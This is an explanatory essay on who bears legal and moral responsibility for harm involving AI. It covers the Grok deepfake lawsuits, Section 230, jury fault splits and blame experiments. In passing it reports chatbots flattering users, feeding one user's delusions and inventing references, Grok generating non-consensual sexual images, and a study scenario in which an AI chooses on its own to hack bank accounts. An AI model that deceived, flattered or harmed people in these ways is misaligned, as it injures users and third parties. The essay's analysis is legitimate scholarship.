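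Estimates of the scale depend on what researchers counted. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of these showed people who appeared to be women. The best-known estimate of the total comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made in eleven days, and estimated that some 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

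The second estimate implies that the sample contained only about a hundred images of children, so it is less precise than the first. The group also counted swimwear and did not look at users' requests, so the 3 million images include some of invented people and some of people who had agreed. Nobody outside the company knows how many real people Grok undressed in images without their consent.

On 8 January xAI limited the feature to paying users. Virginia's lawyers say this "simply made that generation profitable", as OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports. In mid-January X announced measures to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes, and said it would stop "undressing" them where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Virginia alleges that people could still make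 such pictures through Grok's separate app and website. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as still open on 14 October and now focused on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom has not yet issued a provisional finding. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images because Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover that.

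In the United States, the San José plaintiffs want to represent everyone Grok sexualised without consent. Their claims include design defect and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Three teenagers from Tennessee filed a similar suit in March. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer-protection laws. By early December no court had reported a decision on whether the company is liable for the images.

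Virginia's main charge is that the companies misled people about their safeguards. That charge fits better here than it did in the Florida shooting, since someone who trusted X's assurances might have posted photos she would otherwise have kept private. But it offers little help to a child whose father supplied the pictures. Oregon also claims that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice, which covers the child's situation better (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

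### Whether Grok is only a tool

X first placed responsibility on its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account wrote in early January that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences. On 14 January, Musk said that Grok makes images only when users request them. After the two states sued, the safety team said that people had deliberately got round the safeguards.

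In July xAI took this position to court by suing a man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It alleged that he had used Grok to make abuse images in breach of xAI's terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, says this appears to be the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output.

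Users who request such images should face consequences, and few people dispute that. But to conclude that the user *alone* is responsible, the company must also assume that Grok is only a tool.

Grok does more of the work than a pencil does, and its maker has more control over the result. A man who draws his colleague naked chooses every line himself, and the pencil's maker doesn't know what he is drawing and can't stop him. Grok's users needed no skill and typed only a few words, and xAI could screen their requests before Grok drew anything. The company had also decided what Grok should refuse. In another post on 14 January, Musk wrote that with adult content enabled, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones.

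Grok's users supplied a photo of a clothed woman and received a picture of something that was not in the photo. A social network where people upload finished pictures is more like a photocopier, which reproduces whatever someone puts on the glass. Yet even photocopier manufacturers design many colour models to block the copying of banknotes, although the user would be the forger.

The closest comparison is a portrait studio that paints whatever any customer describes and hangs the result in the town square under its own name. If a customer orders a naked portrait of his neighbour, he and the studio both wrong her. It would be a poor excuse for the studio to say that it never paints without an order.

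Grok's owner would still be responsible for the images even if Grok, unlike a painter, does not understand what it is making. A studio owner who replaced his painter with a machine would likewise be responsible for the orders he accepted.

Photo-editing software is a harder case for critics of xAI, because a skilled user can make the same picture with it and few people would blame the software company. The two cases differ in degree. With ordinary photo-editing software, the user does most of the editing, often on his own computer, and the company publishes nothing. If the company added a button that undressed anyone in a photograph, it would be much more like the studio.

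The tool argument is strongest when a user defeats a serious safeguard. The law scholar Jess Miers told Reason that it is "hard to justify holding companies liable" if they took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately evaded them. xAI alleges that the man it sued evaded its precautions in this way. The San José plaintiffs, by contrast, describe plain requests. Virginia alleges that xAI's published standing instructions for Grok told it to "assume good intent" and put few limits on sexual content. A user who tells Grok that the woman in the photo has not consented, as in the Reuters test, has not evaded a safeguard.

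### Section 230 and the part the user never typed

In US law, the dispute over tools arises under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user uploads a fake nude that he made elsewhere, X is generally immune from a civil claim for publishing it.

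The act defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company that helps create a picture is therefore a provider of it and has no immunity for it. Several parties can be providers of the same content, so a claimant does not have to show that the company created it alone.

Every website contributes something to the content it displays, so courts ask whether the company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court considered a site that required people looking for housemates to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that the site had no immunity for requiring those answers and using them to match people, because that was the alleged discrimination, but that it was immune for what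 users chose to write in a blank comments box.

Suppose a user tags Grok under a woman's holiday photo and types a short request to show her naked. Grok generates the harmful part of the resulting picture, a realistic naked body joined to her face. On an ordinary reading of the act, xAI is therefore at least partly responsible for creating that picture.

The same test applies to text. If a user dictates a false sentence about a neighbour and a chatbot posts it word for word, the company has added little. But if the user asks for something nasty about the neighbour and the model invents an affair, the invented affair is the company's material contribution.

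Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, emphasise that a generative tool's output depends on the user's input and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. This is the best argument for immunity. The user asked for nudity, and Grok would also have followed a harmless request, such as adding a hat. But the argument shows only that the user is a provider. A provider need only be responsible "in part" for the content, so it is hard to conclude that the company is not one too.

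The nearest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), concerns advertisements. Investors who had lost money on a Chinese penny stock sued Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, alleging that Meta's generative AI had written parts of them. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. A Reuters journalist had asked Meta's tool for an advertisement about making 10 per cent a week, and the tool added lines about escaping "paycheck to paycheck" living. Seeborg accepted that the tool needed a scammer's inspiration, but held that the added language "is still the creation of Meta".

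If Meta is the creator of advertisement text that a scammer did not write, xAI seems to be the creator of a body that Grok generated for a user. Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that it could not have known about the fraud because software reviewed the advertisements. He reasoned that Meta had chosen to use software.

On the same day, the judge ruled for Meta in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the claimants complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. By that logic, xAI could lose immunity for making a picture while X kept it for recommending the picture. Rulings also vary with what the AI is used for. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites a 2024 case in which a court let X keep its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts.

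*Bouck* is a limited precedent, like the early ruling in Sewell Setzer's case, and Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* suit in June after all. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, explains that the investors got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements. That argument turned their case into a securities claim, which a federal law barred them from bringing under state law. Grok's victims do not face that bar, but after defeating the immunity defence they would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

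No reported ruling had applied Section 230 to Grok's images by early December 2026, and an authoritative ruling may take years. In August, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026) held for a federal appeals court in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Meta could not immediately appeal rulings that denied it immunity. A company that is denied immunity early in a case may therefore have to wait until the case ends to appeal. Techdirt's *liability* reports that a court in Munich has already treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own content, but under German law.

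### Full blame for the user and for the company

The user who asked Grok to undress a stranger meets the conditions for blame more clearly than Adam Raine or Stein-Erik Soelberg did. He was typically not in crisis or deluded about what he was requesting. He knew that the woman was real, had no reason to think she had agreed, and could have chosen not to send the request. Some users may have thought it was a joke, which is a weak excuse because they could easily have imagined how she would feel.

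xAI had control because it decided what Grok would draw and where the images would appear. The San José plaintiffs say that subscribers began asking Grok to undress people soon after they first got access. If so, xAI also had knowledge, because its own records held about a year of such requests before it opened the feature to everyone. That would also make a misuse defence very difficult, since xAI would have already seen this misuse and could have foreseen more of it.

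Neither party's blame reduces the other's. xAI would still have been running a service that undressed strangers in photos for anyone who asked, even if this user had been a decent person. If Grok had refused, the user would still have tried to humiliate a woman, and he might have found another program to do it. He is to blame for targeting her, and the company is to blame for exposing her and anyone else with a photo online to people like him.

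The user and xAI can both be fully to blame without being equally to blame. Theories of complicity treat helpers as more blameworthy when they share the wrongdoer's purpose, and nothing suggests that xAI wished any harm to the woman the user targeted. The user may well be more to blame for a single picture. But he made only one or a few, while the company's choices affected a very large number of people. The 35 state attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January took a similar view. According to *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026), they acknowledged that "bad actors" were involved but still said that Grok "merits special attention".

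The victims bear none of the responsibility, so their actions don't reduce anyone else's share. A woman who posts a holiday photo is no more responsible for a sexualised image made from it than a pedestrian is for a hit-and-run.

### What only the company can do

Three of the San José plaintiffs had X accounts, and the fourth apparently never used X. xAI argued that the three had agreed to sue in Texas because they had clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms. One of them had opened his account in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding him to later versions. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge declined to transfer or pause the case in September, but a federal judge in New York has let another woman's suit go to Texas. Such terms may determine where a victim can sue, but they are not evidence that she agreed to let strangers undress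 her in images.

A victim can report a picture only after she finds it. The user who requested it can apologise and delete his request, but he cannot change what Grok does for the next person. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, the attorneys general asked xAI how it would stop Grok from producing such images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok may edit their content. No victim or user could take these steps across the whole service.

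The last measure is the weakest because it protects only people who have an account and know about the setting. A better default would be for Grok to refuse sexual edits of any photograph of a real person, so that the company would not need to work out who had consented. This would also turn away some people who have consent, such as a woman who wants a revealing picture of herself or a swimwear shop whose models have agreed, but they have other ways to get their pictures. Blocking the images only where they are illegal protects victims less well if the block depends on the user's location, since he may live in a different country from the woman in the photo.

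Grok could also send pictures privately to the user instead of posting them on X. That would spare many victims public humiliation, although the fourth plaintiff's case shows that images can do harm without being posted there.

Once the pictures exist, only xAI can search its records for everything Grok made from a victim's photo, tell her about it and delete the copies the company holds. It may also have to remove them from its training data. A proposed class action from August alleges that xAI reuses abusive images to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. A victim who wants to sue the user may know only his account name, or nothing if he used the separate app. She would then need the company's records to identify the user, whom the company holds responsible.

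## Two jury verdicts that put percentages on shared fault

Even if a user and a company are each fully to blame for harm, a court that awards compensation has to divide it between them. None of the chatbot lawsuits described so far has reached a jury, but two American juries have recently divided responsibility for harm involving other technology. In 2025 a Miami jury split the fault for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla, whose Autopilot system steers a car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury divided responsibility for a young woman's mental health problems between Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube. All the companies have appealed.

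### The Tesla verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing near it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

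Her family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court. According to Fortune (2025), McGee admitted that he had been distracted and settled separately, while Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. On 1 August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence had both caused the harm. Jurors assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). They set the compensation at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo.

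Tesla's share of that is about $42.6 million. McGee's is about $86.4 million, but he was not a defendant and won't pay it, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025).

The jurors also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer instead of compensating a victim. This required clear and convincing evidence that Tesla had knowingly done wrong or consciously disregarded people's safety. McGee's 67 per cent share of the fault did not reduce these damages, so Tesla, with a third of the fault, owes about $243 million, nearly twice the entire loss.

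The claimants said the car should have had three features that it lacked. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists them as geofencing to stop drivers using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that no car on sale in 2019 had all three, and that tests of the most advanced cars showed none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control.

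The tests are good evidence against the complaint about braking but weaker evidence against the one about geofencing, because a driver who cannot switch Autopilot on has less reason to think he can safely look for his phone. Tesla can answer that a driver pressing the accelerator already knows he is driving, but the claimants argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and so made drivers like McGee inattentive.

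Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and no ruling had appeared by early December. In its motion, Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation left after the reduction for other people's fault, which would be about $128 million here. Under that cap, each percentage point of fault assigned to Tesla would change what it owes by about $5.2 million.

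Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that blaming the driver may not work for Tesla with juries. Yet blaming the driver removed two-thirds of the compensation that Tesla would otherwise have owed. OpenAI might welcome a similar split in a case like Suzanne Adams's, where the victim also had no part in using the product. But Stein-Erik Soelberg, the user in that case, was deluded, while McGee, the Tesla driver, was merely careless and could have seen the danger by looking up, so a jury that assigned McGee 67 per cent of the fault would have reason to assign Soelberg less.

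### The social media verdict

Kaley, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., says she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She told jurors she was on social media "all day long" as a child, according to Fortune (2026). TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

Jurors answered the same series of questions about Meta and YouTube. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta first covers whether the company was negligent in designing or running Instagram, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. The remaining questions are whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, whether users would have missed the danger, and whether a reasonable company would have warned them. On 25 March 2026 the jury answered every question against both companies.

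The California jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. It also ordered Meta to pay $2.1 million in punitive damages and YouTube to pay $900,000, according to the National Law Review's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*. These punitive damages followed the 70–30 split, unlike those in Miami. The jurors voted 9–3 on how to divide responsibility, and California requires only nine of twelve to agree, Daily Journal reports.

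Meta's 70 per cent is its share of the responsibility divided between Meta and YouTube, not its share of everything that harmed Kaley. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* on damages has lines only for those two companies, and their percentages "must add up to 100%". If the form had also listed TikTok and Snap, and the jury had assigned them a combined 40 per cent while keeping the 70 to 30 ratio between Meta and YouTube, Meta's figure would have been 42 per cent and YouTube's 18 per cent for the same conduct.

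In Kaley's case, as in Sewell Setzer's and Adam Raine's, a child used a product more and more, and the child or the family later blamed its design. Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video by itself. Plaintiffs in the chatbot lawsuits make similar complaints about stored memories, flattery and follow-up questions.

The cases differ in how much they depend on content. In an order before the trial, Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) allowed Meta to argue that posts and videos had injured Kaley, but the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, noted evidence that Instagram's features draw users into compulsive use. On 9 June 2026 Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. According to The American Bazaar (2026), she held that Section 230, the law protecting services from liability for other people's content, does not cover their own design choices, and noted that jurors had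 repeatedly been told not to consider content. A jury could hardly follow that instruction and also decide whether ChatGPT had encouraged a boy to die. However, the replies come from ChatGPT, not another user, so Section 230 gives OpenAI a weaker reason to keep them from the jury.

Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). No later ruling had appeared by early December. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

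Neither jury had to weigh a company's fault against that of the person who was harmed. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, and Kaley's verdict form had no line for her own conduct. A chatbot case may well require that comparison. The *Special Verdict Form* from an earlier California case against Tesla, over the death of Walter Huang, who crashed in 2018 while using Autopilot, is closer to what jurors would need. Jurors would have used it to divide fault among several parties, including Tesla and the state's road agency, but Tesla settled in 2024, just before trial. On such a form, a child would probably still receive a smaller percentage than an adult, because California holds children to the care expected of a reasonable child of the same age.

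### The same loss under different rules

Suppose a user suffers a $10 million loss after a series of conversations with a chatbot, and a jury assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the user, 45 per cent to the deployer and 15 per cent to the developer. The amount the user receives depends heavily on the state.

California uses pure comparative fault, which reduces compensation only by the user's own share of the fault. The user, who is 40% at fault, receives $6 million of the $10 million, with the deployer paying $4.5 million and the developer $1.5 million.

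Many other states give nothing to claimants who are more than half at fault. This rule makes no difference to a user who is 40 per cent at fault, and a user who is 50 per cent at fault still receives $5 million. At 51 per cent the user receives nothing, compared with $4.9 million in California. Jurors can't measure fault to the nearest percentage point, but the point between 50 and 51 costs the user $5 million. The rule also gives companies a strong reason to spend the trial talking about the user's lies and violations of the terms of use. Florida adopted such a rule in 2023, the year before Sewell died there, so a jury that put most of the fault on him might have left his mother with nothing.

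The outcome changes if the deployer is insolvent, which is a real risk with start-ups. The company behind Character.AI, for example, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Under **several liability**, each company owes only its own share, so the user receives $1.5 million from the developer and loses the deployer's $4.5 million. Under **joint liability**, the user can claim the full $6 million from either company. The developer then pays four times its share and can try to recover the extra from the deployer, but the deployer has no money.

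A compromise in the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model law, spreads the missing $4.5 million over everyone else at fault, including the user. The user is 40 per cent at fault and the developer 15 per cent, so they split the whole loss 40 to 15, and the developer pays about $2.7 million.

| Rule | User's fault | Deployer pays | Developer pays | User receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | 40% | $4.5m | $1.5m | $6m |
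| Bar above half | 40% | $4.5m | $1.5m | $6m |
| Pure comparative fault | 51% | $3.7m | $1.2m | $4.9m |
| Bar above half | 51% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer insolvent, several liability | 40% | 0 | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Deployer insolvent, joint liability | 40% | 0 | $6m | $6m |
| Deployer insolvent, missing share spread | 40% | 0 | $2.7m | $2.7m |

(For the 51 per cent rows, the two companies keep their ratio of three to one.)

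Somebody has to bear the risk that a start-up runs out of money, and the developer is better placed than the user to deal with it. The developer can refuse to supply a deployer that has no insurance, whereas a user cannot inspect a start-up's accounts before asking its chatbot for advice. This supports joint liability, even though it looks harsh on a developer with 15 per cent of the fault, particularly when the user has 40. The case is stronger still when the victim is a bystander. If the user in the example had injured a neighbour instead, the neighbour would have no fault to deduct. With both companies solvent, several liability would make them pay $6 million between them and leave the neighbour to seek the other $4 million from the user, who may be dead or unable to pay. Under joint liability, either company would owe the full $10 million.

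Florida mostly uses several liability, which is why Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation rather than $129 million. Since 1986, California has kept joint liability for economic losses, such as lost wages, but made liability several for pain and grief. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeal court recognised an exception for companies in the chain that made and sold a single defective product, which remain jointly liable for all the damages. If courts treat a chatbot as a product and its model as the defective part, a developer that only rented out the model could have to pay a bankrupt deployer's entire share.

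The gunman's share raises a separate problem in Vandana Joshi's lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a man was shot in a Walmart car park, and the Florida Supreme Court refused to let the store reduce its liability by assigning fault to the attacker. Otherwise a business that failed to guard against a crime could use that crime to reduce what it owed. In 2023 the state changed this rule for owners and operators of property, a group that does not obviously include OpenAI.

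### Why blame need not add up to 100 per cent

The percentages divide a single sum, so the damages must add up to the victim's total loss. If two companies each paid all of a $10 million loss, the victim would receive $20 million. Once one company has paid in full, the other owes the victim nothing, although the first can ask it for a contribution.

Nobody can remove another person's blame in this way. A murderer who recruits nine partners doesn't reduce his guilt to a tenth. The Miami verdict fits this view better than its percentages suggest. If the jurors had thought Tesla was only a third as bad as a wholly responsible company, they would have had little reason to punish it with a sum larger than the loss.

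Some philosophers reject the idea that responsibility divides into fixed shares. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), denied that responsibility is like a bucket, with less left in it after someone has taken some out. He was discussing people who persuade others to do wrong, which is close to the accusation against several chatbots. Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that each member of a group can be as responsible for an outcome as if he had acted alone.

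Alex Kaiserman gives the clearest argument in *Responsibility and the "Pie Fallacy"* (2021). How responsible someone is depends on that person, the outcome and the relation between them. Discovering that somebody else was also responsible changes none of these. A jury that learns a second company was careless has therefore learned nothing new about the first.

Yet Kaiserman defends proportional shares of *compensation* in *Partial Liability* (2017). He argues that a wrongdoer should pay only to the extent that the wrong contributed to the loss, because a duty to repair harm should match what one did to cause it. This is a serious objection to joint liability, since the developer in the example did not do the deployer's part. I think it is weaker when a blameless victim would otherwise go unpaid, because proportional shares then treat the two companies fairly at the victim's expense.

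In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues that people who could together relieve suffering must each do only what would be fair if everyone helped, and need not make up for those who do nothing. His principle concerns helping strangers, so a developer can't use it to refuse to make up for a deployer that neglects its safety checks. A company whose own model encourages violence has a duty not to do harm, and other people's failures don't reduce that duty.

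### Counting the changes that would have mattered

Computer scientists have proposed a measure of responsibility that doesn't assume a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that party did. If the party's conduct was not a cause at all, its degree of responsibility is zero. Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, each of the six could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered. Each voter's responsibility is then 1/6.

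Suppose the developer did not train its model for long conversations, the deployer had no crisis filter, and an outside firm failed to supply human reviewers. If any one of these safeguards would have prevented the harm, each company could have prevented it without any change by the others. For each company, *k* is therefore 0 and responsibility is 1/(0 + 1), or 1, which makes the total for all three 3.

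If preventing the harm took two of the three safeguards, no company could have prevented it alone, but each could have if one other company had added its safeguard. So *k* is 1 for each company, and each one's responsibility is 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2, for a total of 1.5. This improves on a simple test of whether the harm would have happened anyway, which would excuse all three companies. The figures happen to add up to 1 only if all three safeguards were necessary, in which case each is 1/3.

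Chockler and Halpern calculate blame separately, as the responsibility a party would expect to have given what it believed beforehand. If the developer thought there was a 50 per cent chance that its safeguard alone would be enough, a 30 per cent chance that two safeguards would be necessary, and a 20 per cent chance that nothing would help, its degree of blame would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.65. A company that never tested its model might believe that nothing would help and so score zero, so a fair calculation should use what a careful company would have believed.

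The measure also ignores whether anyone acted wrongly. Suzanne Adams might have lived if she had not shared a house with her son, so she too could receive a high degree of responsibility for her own death. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a refinement that considers what is normal. Under it, a mother's living with her son would be a less natural choice of cause than a chatbot's feeding his delusions. Even with this refinement, a jury needs a view about what people ought to do before it can turn such numbers into shares of fault.

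### What the jurors might be measuring

The jurors in Kaley's case had to assign percentages of "responsibility", a word that could mean causal weight, fault or ability to prevent the harm. The percentages could differ greatly depending on which meaning a juror used.

If the crash in Key Largo required both McGee's inattention and Tesla's defect, each has a Chockler–Halpern score of 1. An equal split would make Tesla pay $64.5 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million. The jurors' 67–33 split therefore seems to reflect something besides causal dependence. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio doubts that causation comes in degrees in *More of a Cause?* (2020). Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees argued that it does in *Degrees of Causation* (2009), but jurors cannot be expected to calculate those degrees from chat logs.

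It is more natural to read the percentages as measures of fault. Jurors can compare how far each party fell short of reasonable care, and most people would agree that driving without looking is a serious failure. The comparison is awkward under strict liability, because a company can be liable for a defect without having been careless. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court acknowledged the objection that juries would be comparing apples and oranges, but allowed the comparison. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Apportionment* (2000) has jurors consider both the conduct and the strength of its causal connection to the harm, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

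Assigning responsibility by ability to prevent harm would often shift it towards companies. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. McGee could have avoided his crash by looking up, but Tesla could reduce inattention among all its drivers. A user in a crisis may find it very hard to stop a conversation that a deployer could interrupt automatically. But an adult who invents a cover story to get past a sound safeguard can avoid the harm more easily than the company can, by not lying.

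Percentages are a poor guide to how much prevention is worth. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit makes the related point that what matters is the difference a person's choice makes, which a share of the total can hide. In his example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing together on a platform, which seems to give each rescuer credit for 25 lives. But if a fifth person is ready to take one rescuer's place, that rescuer should go and save ten other people instead, since the miners will be saved either way.

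The same mistake can make a safeguard look too expensive. Suppose the developer could be sure of preventing the $10 million loss by spending $3 million. The safeguard is worthwhile, but under several liability the developer would owe only 15 per cent of the loss, or $1.5 million, so it would save money by doing nothing. The deployer, which would owe $4.5 million, would have reason to pay the developer to add the safeguard, unless it expected to go bankrupt before it had to pay for the loss.

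## Experiments on how people divide blame between user and AI

Juries don't explain the percentages of blame they assign. To learn what influences how people divide blame, researchers give volunteers invented cases, change a detail and compare the answers. Since 2023, several teams have done this with cases in which a person and an AI model caused harm together.

### Less credit, but no less blame

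One large experiment grew out of a philosophical argument by Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), they claimed that people who use a language model earn less credit for good output but are still to blame for bad output. A person must put in effort, show some talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit, but can deserve blame just for being careless. Suppose a man has ChatGPT write a guide to wild mushrooms and posts it without reading it. He has done little to earn praise if the guide is excellent, but he is to blame if it lists a poisonous species as edible, because he should have checked it.

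The argument is about people who use a model's text in ways that affect others. It fits the mushroom guide better than the chats of Adam Raine, who published nothing and was the person harmed. It also does not change the developer's share of responsibility, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues want developers to reduce the risks too.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,802 people in four countries in the summer of 2023. The researchers registered their predictions beforehand, which makes it harder to fit a theory to the results. Participants read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and published it. Robin had written the post without AI, generated it with a standard model, or generated it with a personalised model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post was either useful or full of disinformation. Each participant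 read one version and rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

| Country | Credit: standard model v. no AI | Credit: personalised v. standard | Blame: standard model v. no AI | Blame: personalised v. standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6* | no data | +3.7 |

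(Differences in average score, in points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. A programming error spoiled the no-AI data from Singapore.)

These results support the argument fairly well. In all three countries with full data, using a standard model reduced Robin's credit for the useful post but did not significantly reduce the blame for the harmful one. Personalising the model restored most of the lost credit in Britain and the United States. The gain in those two countries and Singapore was 0.58 to 0.68 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. Participants in every country also gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one, but Earp and colleagues warn that a point of credit may not equal a point of blame.

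The exceptions are harder to explain. Chinese participants gave no clear extra credit for using a personalised model, and the extra blame they gave for using one was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for experience with AI and attitudes to it. British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of model than for using none. Earp and colleagues suggest that people may suspect a personalised model of repeating faults in the user's own writing, but this can't explain why British participants also blamed Robin more for using the standard model. Perhaps they thought trusting any chatbot was careless.

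Users may show self-serving bias, the habit of taking credit for successes and blaming something else for failures. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, a 2026 experiment, students who used ChatGPT freely showed more of this bias than students who also had to reflect (0.42 against 0.21 on the researchers' index).

### Adding the company and the model

Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin, but Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students rate the responsibility of three parties. The students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. On average, the students gave the company 70 out of 100 for responsibility, the AI 49 and the patients 43. They disagreed sharply about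 the AI, most often giving it 0, 50 or 100.

People are less likely to blame the company when they don't notice anything wrong. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven short exchanges, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it invented academic references, 13 held the model responsible and 11 the company. When it flattered someone about their intelligence, 6 held the user responsible, and one complained that users "just blindly trust" the model.

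Only half the participants spotted the flattery, while 31 of the 34 spotted sexual role-play with a child. Shi and colleagues found that people tended to blame the company when they saw a reply as deceptive, and were more likely to blame the model or the user when the reply seemed normal. This could hurt claimants such as the Raines, whose complaint is partly about flattery. But the participants were few and all under 30, so the counts are a poor guide to what a jury would think.

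Blame also depends on who chose the harmful step. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants scored each party separately, so the scores didn't have to add up to 100. When the user asked the system to make money and it chose to hack on its own, the AI's average blame was 74 and the user's was 50. When the user told it to hack, the user's blame rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47. Participants blamed humans more than AI for the same choice. A person who decided to hack after an AI told him to make money scored 94, compared with 74 for the AI when the roles were reversed.

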